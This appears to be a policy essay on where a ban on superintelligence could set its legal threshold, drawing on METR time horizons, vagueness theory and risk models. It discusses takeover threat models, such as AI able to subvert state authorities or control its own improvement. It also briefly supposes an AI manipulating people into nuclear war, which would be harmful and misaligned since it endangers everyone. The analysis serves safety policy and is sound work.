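# Incremental AI progress and safety margins below a superintelligence threshold

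## What a ban on superintelligence has to draw a line through

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across intellectual work. Several leading AI companies say their goal is to build it. Since 2025 a campaign has asked governments to ban it, and in 2026 legislators in London and Washington put forward bills to do so.

A ban on superintelligence has to specify a level of capability, or of some proxy for capability, above which building an AI system is an offence. AI systems improve through many modest gains, and the level that worries campaigners may not be the best place to set the limit. A lower limit would leave a safety margin, but it would also outlaw systems that are useful and perhaps harmless. Whether a margin makes sense, and how wide it should be, depends on the ban's purpose, how AI systems improve, and how well anyone can measure them.

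### The target

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly backs it. More than 71,000 people have signed, and the first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, since it states the conditions under which the prohibition would end.

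The sentence that people signed doesn't define superintelligence. A paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has the looser wording "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) has a third version, "vastly more capable than humans".

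These differences hardly matter in a petition, but they would in a statute, because the same AI system can excel on hard tests and fail at basic tasks. A system that beat every human at four-fifths of all cognitive tasks and did poorly on the rest would be a superintelligence under the press release's wording but not under the statement's.

Another way to define the target leaves human test-takers out of it and asks what a system could do to the people in charge. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group drafted for the British Parliament, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The authorities in question are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. (The member of parliament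 Alex Sobel took the bill up in September 2026 without government support, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported.)

A system can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. One that is extraordinarily skilled at breaking into computers, but at nothing else, might defeat a state's authorities while losing to ordinary people at most tasks. The power-based definition also depends on the state's defenses. If the police and the army harden their networks, a system that met the definition last year may no longer meet it, though the system itself hasn't changed. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, covers systems that meet either kind of definition, and its comparison with humans starts lower, at systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

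These wordings all describe a level of capability, but none includes a test that a developer or a court could use to measure how far below that level a given system is.

### How a system comes about and keeps changing

The AI systems that a ban has to draw a line through are also less solid than the word "system" suggests. At the core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how strongly its many simple processing units act on one another. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the model's mistakes on many examples.

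The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean the data, then pre-train the model, which is what most people mean by "a training run". During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task.

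Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so reinforcement learning can run at scale with little human labour. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results and decide the model is finished.

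Next, developers build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, can let a model make plans, keep notes, browse the web and operate a computer, which turns it into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps. Better scaffolding makes a model more capable without changing its weights.

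Using more computation per answer also makes AI systems more capable. "Reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they reply, and developers train them to do this well. In 2025, such systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

After release, developers keep fine-tuning the model and connecting it to new sources of information, so capabilities accumulate from one round to the next without a new pre-training run. Other developers can also benefit through distillation, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets others catch up cheaply.

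An increment is one gain in capability, whether from a training run, an update, a new tool or learning in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and longer pre-training. According to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents blur the phases of development, testing and deployment that standard descriptions of an AI system's life treat as fairly distinct, and tests before release are a poor guide to what an agent will do in operation. A legislator who wants to regulate "a model" or "a system" therefore has to decide whether last month's version and today's are the same thing.

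### How capability is scored

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions scored as a percentage. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a much better model gets nearly the same score, so a single benchmark is poorly suited to defining a line that may lie well above existing systems. Two other scales can measure higher levels of capability.

One measure is the time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of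 about 4 minutes.

The calculation shows why people read this scale in doublings. Let *p* be the chance that a system completes a task that takes a human time *t*. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their starting point, the fitted curve is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where α is higher for abler systems and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At even odds *p* is one half and the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β and the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Each time a system's α rises by β, its horizon doubles. Equal steps in ability, on this model, are equal multiples of time.

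Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest measurements, from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that on these figures the best models complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

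A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not the time it takes to do them. A system with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares systems with someone new to the project, working on a self-contained task that a computer can mark, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do half of everything a professional does in two hours. The 50% success rate on the test's tasks is also an average. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

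Doublings also differ in how much harder the tasks become. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The scale is less reliable for very long tasks for a different reason. Most work that takes people months involves other people, and METR's tasks do not, so METR (2026) warns that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

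The other far-reaching scale is a composite index, which pools many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Such an index borrows a statistical method from school testing, in which each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. A model that gets hard questions right earns a high ability score even if it was never tested on easy ones, so tests of different difficulty can share one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed two points on a thermometer. A composite index covers a wider range of tasks than a time horizon, but a score of 150 doesn't correspond to anything outside the tests.

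A system's measured capability can depend heavily on the choice of scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That is a difference of more than five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. A legal limit of "one working week" would put a system over the limit on one of these measures and well under it on the other, even without the ordinary errors in the scores.

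### The dangerous level and the illegal level

A speed limit is a number that police can check. Legislators set it to address a danger that has no exact starting point, since a car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one mile an hour over the limit. A ban on superintelligence also involves both a checkable limit and a danger with no exact starting point, and public argument often confuses the two.

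The superintelligence threshold, **S**, is the level of capability that a ban exists to keep any system from reaching. Its location is a matter of fact, and people can be wrong about it. The trigger level, **T**, is the lower level at which legislators choose to have the prohibition start. The margin is the distance from T up to S.

A draft treaty shows how far apart T and S can be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic and the usual unit for training computation.) Scher and colleagues do not believe that superintelligence begins there, but they argue for a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could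 be disastrous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeded the limit when they wrote. Their T therefore lies below systems that people use every day. It is also measured in computation, whereas S is a level of capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation each year, so a T fixed in FLOP moves closer to S over time.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts widely agreed that training computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks. They also favoured different thresholds for different purposes. For example, one threshold might trigger closer scrutiny of a system, and another a halt to its development.

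A third level, the point of no return (**P**), lies below S. Once AI passes P, nobody can reliably prevent some system from reaching S. The usual candidate for P is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better ones. Scher and colleagues expect that such systems could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they want development to halt before such systems exist. If they are right, a ban has to keep AI below P, and a law that restricts only systems between P and S would come too late.

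```
 less capable                                      more capable
 ────────────┬────────────────────┬───────────────────┬───────►
             T                    P                   S
        prohibition          prevention is       superintelligence
          begins          no longer reliable

             ├────── margin ──────┤     if the danger to avoid is P
             ├──────────────── margin ────────────────┤     if it is S
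```

The spacing in the drawing is arbitrary. People disagree about whether P exists as a distinct level and how near it might be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set a threshold for AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, believes that the company has already crossed it (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version of that assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Even if Anthropic has crossed its threshold, a doubled pace of research does not by itself mean that the ability to stop has been lost.

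A legislature that aims to keep every system below S must decide whether to forbid only S or also the approach to it. If it forbids the approach, it must say how far back the ban begins and whether that distance is measured from S or from P. It also needs a scale that lets a developer determine, before the next increment, which side of T the result will fall on.

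## Why no single step seems to cross the line

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one, so two grains don't make a heap either, and nor do three. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out premise by premise, in roughly this form:

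1. A single grain is not a heap.
2. If a single grain is not a heap, neither are two.
3. If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
4. The same holds at every number up to 999,999.
5. So a million grains are not a heap.

Each premise looks true, and each inference is about the simplest in logic. The conclusion is false.

A series of AI models gives the same result. Call GPT-4, with its time horizon of about four minutes, M₀, and imagine that every later model has a horizon 1% longer than the one before. After some 640 steps the horizon is a working week, roughly where METR found the best models in November 2026. M₂₀₀₀ completes projects that would take one person more than 14,000 working years. If it could do so in every field of intellectual work, few people would deny that it was superintelligent. Yet the argument runs:

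1. M₀ is not superintelligent.
2. If M₀ is not superintelligent, neither is M₁, which is only 1% better.
3. The same holds for each later pair, up to M₁₉₉₉ and M₂₀₀₀.
4. So M₂₀₀₀ is not superintelligent.

A developer charged over any one release could argue that such a small improvement can't turn a model that isn't superintelligent into one that is. But a prosecutor could run the argument in reverse. M₂₀₀₀ is superintelligent, and a model very slightly weaker than a superintelligence surely is one too, so after 2,000 steps down, GPT-4 was already a superintelligence in 2023. Something must be wrong with reasoning that could be used to clear or convict every developer, but philosophers disagree about what.

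The example also makes the problem look simpler than it is, because it uses a single scale. Counting hairs nearly settles whether someone is bald, but no single scale settles whether an AI system is superintelligent, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. Similarly, when two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer as to which is redder. A legislator setting a threshold therefore has to choose a scale first, which is itself a major decision.

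### Which premise fails

On the epistemic theory, one of the 2,000 conditional premises is false. "Heap" and "superintelligent" have exact boundaries, which depend on how people use the words in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would have a precise limit that no developer or court could find. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, argues that someone can know that a model is not superintelligent only if a very slightly better model would not be superintelligent either. A developer therefore could not know that a model just below the boundary was legal, and would have to leave a safety margin to be sure of obeying the law.

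Supervaluationists think that speakers never finished fixing what words like "superintelligent" mean. There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, with the cutoff at M₁₂₀₀, say, or at M₁₃₀₀, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Every precise version has a cutoff somewhere, so it is true that some step crosses the line. But the versions put the cutoff at different steps, so it is not true of any particular step that it crosses the line. The general claim that no step crosses the line is therefore false, even though no premise about a particular step is false. On this view, a legislature can adopt any of the acceptable cutoffs without misusing the word.

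Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "this model is not superintelligent" is completely true of M₀ (degree 1), completely false of M₂₀₀₀ (degree 0), and loses truth evenly in between. In the standard version of the theory, a conditional falls short of full truth by however much its second half is less true than its first:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2000} = 0.9995$$

Each premise is therefore only 0.0005 short of completely true, which is why people accept it. But over 2,000 steps those shortfalls add up to 1, leaving the conclusion with no support. The natural legal counterpart is a set of duties that grow with capability, such as heavier testing or stricter security. A ban is harder to apply by degrees. David Friedman, an economist who writes on law, imagines the light from a neighbour's window growing step by step into a megawatt laser beam. He argues that unless legal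 remedies are continuous too, the law ultimately sets an arbitrary point at which the light becomes an assault.

The philosopher Diana Raffman proposes that when someone judging a series of gradually changing shades finally switches from "not blue" to "blue", she also becomes willing to call several of the earlier shades blue, though she denied it moments before. Critics object that this explains how speakers behave but does not resolve the paradox. For a legislature designing a regulator, though, behaviour is what matters. If Raffman is right, when an agency that judges models one at a time first calls one superintelligent, it will think the same of several it has already approved.

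All these theories also face the problem of higher-order vagueness, which is that the unclear cases don't begin at a clear point. If M₉₀₀ is definitely not superintelligent and M₁₁₀₀ is doubtful, no single step between them seems to create the doubt. A law against any system "not clearly below superintelligence" would therefore replace one vague boundary with another, and "material improvement" in a draft law has the same problem. A numerical threshold, such as "a time horizon above 40 hours", avoids this kind of vagueness, though it may be hard to measure.

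### What a court would do with the bare word

A legislature could still use the vague word and leave the hard cases to judges. The judge's task may then depend on which theory of vagueness is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott explains that if the epistemic theory is true, every case has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. If borderline cases have no right answer, the judge has to choose, and the losing party bears a liability that was not settled when it acted.

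In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk doubts that much of this matters in practice. He considers a judge who must decide whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers a skateboard. Scott Soames had argued that vague words are valuable because they let lawmakers delegate such cases to people who will know more, and that the epistemic theory can't account for this value. Silk replies that it can, since the lawmakers' purpose may be among the facts that fix what "vehicle" covers. That seems right, so a parliament needn't wait for philosophers to agree. But it does need to decide whether to let courts settle what counts as superintelligence through individual prosecutions.

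There are good reasons not to leave the threshold vague in a criminal ban. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is unconstitutionally vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning, according to Middle Tennessee State University's guide to the doctrine. Endicott mentions a principle of interpretation under which vague criminal laws apply only in clear cases. A court that followed it would convict nobody until a system was plainly superintelligent. The practical limit would then lie at the top of the unclear region, whereas a safety margin would put it below that region.

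### A vague word and a hidden fact

The phrase "thick ice" is vague, but the ice on a particular lake gives way under a particular truck at a definite thickness, which the driver doesn't know. Defining "thick" as 30 centimetres would settle any argument about the word without changing the thickness at which the ice breaks.

Discussions of superintelligence often treat these two problems as one. Whether M₁₂₅₀ counts as a superintelligence depends partly on how we use the word, but whether its operators could still shut it down if it resisted is a factual question, which may have a definite answer that nobody knows. Charles Sanders Peirce drew this distinction in a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called a statement vague when the doubt comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than the interpreter's ignorance.

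The two problems need different remedies. A legislature can remove vagueness by setting the trigger level T at any number it likes, but it cannot move the superintelligence threshold S if S is the level at which human control actually fails. The sorites argument is also less persuasive when the threshold is a hidden fact of this kind. Many people find it hard to believe that one grain makes a heap, but everyone can believe that one extra kilogram breaks the ice. If danger begins abruptly, the claim that no single step matters is false, and any given step might be the fatal one. If danger instead grows gradually, each step does a little harm and none is fatal.

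### The self-torturer

Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, compares lawmakers in London to the frog in slowly heating water, which doesn't notice the danger until it is too late. A more disturbing case is someone who sees the whole course ahead and still has what looks like a good reason for every step.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony), and neighbouring settings feel identical. He can repeatedly choose to stay where he is or go up by one, but he can never go back down. In the version Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, each advance earns him $100,000. Since the next setting feels no worse, taking the money seems sensible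 every time. At the top he has $100 million and would give it all back to be free of the pain.

One reply is that he has misjudged the steps. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suppose that he tries the settings many times beforehand, in mixed order, and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. On this view, the settings do differ, and he should count the difference against moving up a setting. (Two AI models that look equal in one round of testing can also differ over many rounds.) Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels now, and that the puzzle remains even if he can just barely feel each step, because a slight increase in pain still looks worth $100,000.

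They also insist that a single step, taken alone, can be perfectly reasonable. For example, a man with chronic back pain is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, with no further offers to follow. He should surely be free to accept, even if his pain is already at the level where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. A good solution has to allow this single step while still ruling out the whole series.

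"Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" bases its solution on vague projects, such as writing a book. No single hour of work is essential, and on many afternoons something else is more attractive, but an author who gives in every afternoon never writes the book. The paper argues that avoiding serious pain is a project of this kind. The project doesn't set an exact stopping point for the self-torturer, who is paid for each tiny increase in pain, but it does require him to stop in time, although at each setting he would rather go one further. Quinn similarly advised choosing an acceptable stopping point beforehand and keeping to it.

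*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that the aim of avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, since less pain is always better and no blurred level counts as "enough". Arithmetic supports this objection, because if the pain of 1,000 steps outweighs 1,000 payments, the average step adds more pain than its payment makes up for, and at least some steps are bad bargains however they feel. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the case doesn't escape the ordinary paradox of the heap and so gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that every advance is better for the self-torturer than staying put, but denies that he always ought to advance.

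The dispute affects how to choose a limit. If the harm increases gradually with each step, a legislature should try to estimate the point at which the next step would do more harm than good, and stop there. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there may be no best point to stop, only many that are early enough. On either view, the harmlessness of a single step is a poor argument for taking every step.

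### When different people turn the dial

Like the self-torturer, AI developers earn money from each step, and they cannot recall a model once its weights are public. But the self-torturer has felt the pain at setting 1,000, while nobody has experienced a superintelligence. He is also the only one harmed by his choices, whereas a company that releases a slightly more dangerous model keeps the revenue and exposes everyone to the danger.

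The largest difference is that the self-torturer is one person. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a version of him who forgets each earlier step and has no reason to expect another. He also ends in agony, but he seems rational throughout because he faces each choice in isolation. Strangers who each turned the dial once, unaware of the others, would have the same excuse.

AI companies know what came before and expect more to come, but they don't control the series. Suppose that the strangers know about each other and all feel the pain. If one refuses and the next will turn the dial anyway, the refusal costs her $100,000 and spares her no pain. Advice to pick a stopping point and keep to it doesn't help her much, because others will keep turning the dial. The parallel therefore fails for a developer with determined rivals, but it holds better for a government, or a group of governments, that can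 make one decision to cover all the steps.

But governments have a similar weakness. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats slippery slopes as chains of arguments, in which one justified decision makes the next more likely. A regulator that approves M₉₀₀ will soon hear that M₉₀₁ is only 1% better, and it can answer that argument by pointing to a numerical limit fixed in advance.

### Why the law draws arbitrary lines

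Losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so by sorites reasoning nobody could break a rule against driving on bald tyres. Lawmakers deal with this as they do with speeding, by setting a numerical limit. In Britain, the minimum tread depth is 1.6 millimetres.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer spent much of his career on rules like this. *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection in his memory, describes his view that the law draws bright lines through a messy world so that people can predict its results and officials can administer it. Age limits work the same way. Many 17-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than many adults, but a fixed voting age spares the state from testing everyone's maturity and keeps officials from abusing such a test. Endicott (2014), in *Arbitrariness*, counts a decision as arbitrary if it lacks reason. By that standard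 the tread rule is acceptable, because there are good reasons to have a figure even though nothing favours 1.6 millimetres over 1.7.

Vague rules can cover cases that precise ones miss. Endicott notes that traffic law needs its vague rule against careless driving as well as its precise rule about red lights, because people can drive badly in too many ways to list. Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends an old Ohio law against driving faster than was "reasonable", which required drivers to use their judgment. A rule against building AI "that its makers cannot control" would require the same of developers, and would cover dangers that no benchmark measures. But courts can apply a reasonableness test after a crash, and other drivers can learn from the verdict. With superintelligence, there might be no later chance to apply the lesson. That favours a numerical threshold for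 the prohibition itself, perhaps with a vague duty of care below it.

A bright-line ban based on measured capability also gives developers a motive to test less. In the Schauer collection, John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser model a firm with a similar motive. The firm gains from running a pilot project if the results stay private (an expected payoff of 128, against 125 without the pilot), but loses if a rival can obtain them (112). The ban would therefore have to make testing compulsory, or hold developers liable for what a proper test would have found.

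### Where in the unclear region

The arguments for having a bright line apply equally well wherever in the unclear region it is drawn. If that region runs from M₉₀₀ to M₁₅₀₀, a limit at M₉₀₀ is as predictable and easy to administer as one at M₁₅₀₀, and both are consistent with the meaning of "superintelligence". A legislature may therefore put the line anywhere in the region, but it can't defend a low line just by saying that the law has to draw one somewhere.

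Choosing where to draw a line means choosing which mistakes to accept. In a series of rulings from 2005 to 2012, the US Supreme Court restricted the punishments that juveniles may receive, using age as a stand-in for culpability. Berg points out in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice* that such rules guarantee that some young offenders get less punishment than they deserve. That is defensible if punishing a child too harshly is the worse error, which is a judgment about justice. The law professor Orin Kerr makes the general point that drawing a line requires identifying the values at stake and choosing the rule that best serves them.

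Choosing a cutoff also takes information. Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that nobody can do it sensibly without a shared way to represent amounts of what is being divided, or at least knowledge of the consequences of different cutoffs. He gives the example of jurors who must separate ordinary from extreme recklessness without knowing what sentence each carries. A legislator choosing between M₉₀₀ and M₁₅₀₀ needs to know which useful systems the lower limit would outlaw, and how likely it is that control fails somewhere between the two. If losing control would be far worse than losing those systems, and impossible to undo, there is a strong case for the lower limit, whether or not the word "superintelligence" is vague.

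It gives even less support to a limit far below the unclear region, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Only the hidden fact can justify a line there, because people don't know where the danger starts or how close each new system comes to it.

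## The risk of each step when the danger point is unknown

The driver on the frozen lake doesn't know how much weight the ice will bear, but can still judge some weights more likely to break it than others. We can judge levels of AI capability in the same way. Suppose disaster follows at some definite level of capability, either the superintelligence threshold S or the point of no return P, and call that level the danger point. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability, in someone's best judgment, that the danger point is at or below level *x*.

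Say that AI has reached level *a* safely, and that any disaster would be immediate and obvious. The danger point must then lie above *a*, which had a probability of 1 − *F*(*a*) at the start. The next increment takes AI from *a* to *b*. It is fatal if the danger point lies between them, which had a probability of *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*). For people who have survived as far as *a*, the risk of the step is therefore

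$$\frac{F(b)-F(a)}{1-F(a)}$$

Suppose that the danger point is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. The first step has a risk of 1/10. If it proves safe, nine candidates remain, so the second has a risk of 1/9, the third 1/8, and so on up to the tenth, which is certain to be fatal. The chance of surviving the first five is

$$\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{8}{9}\times\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{6}{7}\times\tfrac{5}{6}=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

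The odds of disaster by the fifth step are even, although none of those steps had a risk above 1/6.

Some people think there are fewer than ten steps left. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, they discuss how many breakthroughs separate today's AI from systems that can build smarter ones: "It could be one breakthrough. It could be five." If every number from one to five is equally likely, the next breakthrough has a 1/5 chance of being the last one needed. If the first two aren't enough, the third has a 1/3 chance.

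Most of the numbers in the product above cancel, and the same happens with any *F*. The chance of getting safely from *a* to a higher level *c* is (1 − *F*(*c*))/(1 − *F*(*a*)), however many stops there are on the way. Dividing one large step into a hundred small ones lowers the risk of each step but leaves the total risk unchanged. Small steps reduce the total risk only if developers learn something between them beyond the fact that the earlier steps were safe.

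### What a safe record is worth

If the danger point is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, each success makes the next step riskier. Under some other distributions, each success makes the next step safer. For example, if the chance of surviving *n* steps is 9/(9 + *n*), the first step again has a risk of 1/10, but the second has a risk of 1/11 and the third 1/12. In the intermediate case, every step has the same risk, so surviving one step doesn't change the risk of the next.

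| | Ten equally likely steps | Constant risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of step 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of step 5, if reached | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Risk of step 10, if reached | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of surviving five steps | 50% | 59% | 64% |
| Chance of surviving ten steps | 0% | 35% | 47% |

Whether past safety is reassuring depends on which column applies, and a short safe record is weak evidence about that. Five safe steps are only slightly more likely under falling risk than under the ten-step assumption. Rising risk is a reasonable assumption for someone confident that the danger lies within a known range, while falling risk is more reasonable for someone who has no idea whether it is ten steps away or ten thousand.

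A developer's safe record can also lower the chance that a danger point lies ahead while raising the risk of its next release. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the book's website, quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. If the top of his range is spread evenly over ten steps, with a 75% chance that there is no danger point, the first step carries a risk of 1/40. After nine safe steps, the probability that a danger point lies ahead has fallen from 1/4 to 1/31, but the risk of the next step has risen to 1/31.

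There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate *F*, so it has to come from arguments about what makes a system dangerous. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 essay, gives a reason to put some of the probability well below human-level general ability. An AI that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image. Two people who disagree about whether that is plausible will have different estimates of *F*, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same safe releases even if both calculate correctly.

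### A ladder in the dark

In a parable that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before: $10 billion, $50 billion, $250 billion, $1.25 trillion. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

The payments matter as much as the uncertainty about which rung is fatal. Suppose each safe rung multiplies a company's money by five, and the company cares only about money, counting its own destruction as merely losing what it has. It will climb whenever the risk of the next rung is below 80%, because a one-in-five chance of five times the money breaks even. If the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of ten, the ninth has a risk of 1/2 once the first eight have proved safe, so the company climbs it and refuses only the tenth. From the start, this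 policy has a nine-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and the company could follow it while knowing all the odds exactly.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die". That follows if the ladder has a lethal top within reach and climbers learn nothing about it until they get there. Transformer accepts that shutting everything down now may be sensible if no "warning shot" will come first, since the next training run could be fatal. But the parable doesn't show which rung to stop on, because that also depends on what the lower rungs are worth.

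### How far to go

Economists have worked on this problem for climate change, because warming might push an ice sheet or an ocean current past a threshold that nobody can locate. The basic rule is to keep going until the gain from going slightly further no longer exceeds the expected loss:

$$\text{gain from going slightly further}=\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)}\times D(x)$$

Here *D*(*x*) is the loss if disaster happens at level *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the rate at which *F* rises there. The fraction, called the hazard rate, is the earlier formula for the risk of a step, applied to a very small step. A larger loss lowers the stopping point. If the loss is human extinction, the gain has to be enormous or the hazard rate close to zero to justify another step.

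In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) credit an early version of this result to the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel. A planner who starts below the stopping point should rise to it and stay there. One already above it should usually stay put, because every level reached so far has proved safe and retreating gains nothing. For AI, staying put would mean freezing capability without withdrawing existing models.

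If passing the danger point causes immediate disaster, and the disaster is equally bad however far a step overshoots, many small steps to a given stopping point carry the same total risk as one large step. A planner may as well take the large step and get the benefits sooner. Small steps make sense if a larger overshoot makes the disaster worse. That may be true of AI, since people might be able to contain a system slightly beyond the danger point but not one far beyond it.

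The advice also depends on what happens after the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, increasingly so over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. This means continuing more carefully and stopping sooner. But their policymaker survives the tipping point and adapts to the altered climate, whereas nobody could adapt after an extinction. AI also has many developers rather than one planner. A 2017 model by Florian Diekert is closer to the AI case. As Liski and Salanié describe it, crossing the threshold harms everyone, so each user of the resource has a selfish reason to be cautious but none to consider the harm to others.

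### When the ice cracks before it breaks

All of this assumes that disaster comes as soon as the danger point is crossed. Liski and Salanié drop that assumption. They imagine a skater moving out from the shore over thinning ice, which cracks some time before it gives way. In their model the planner doesn't notice the crack, so survival no longer proves that the present level is safe. They call the probability that past steps have already set off a catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

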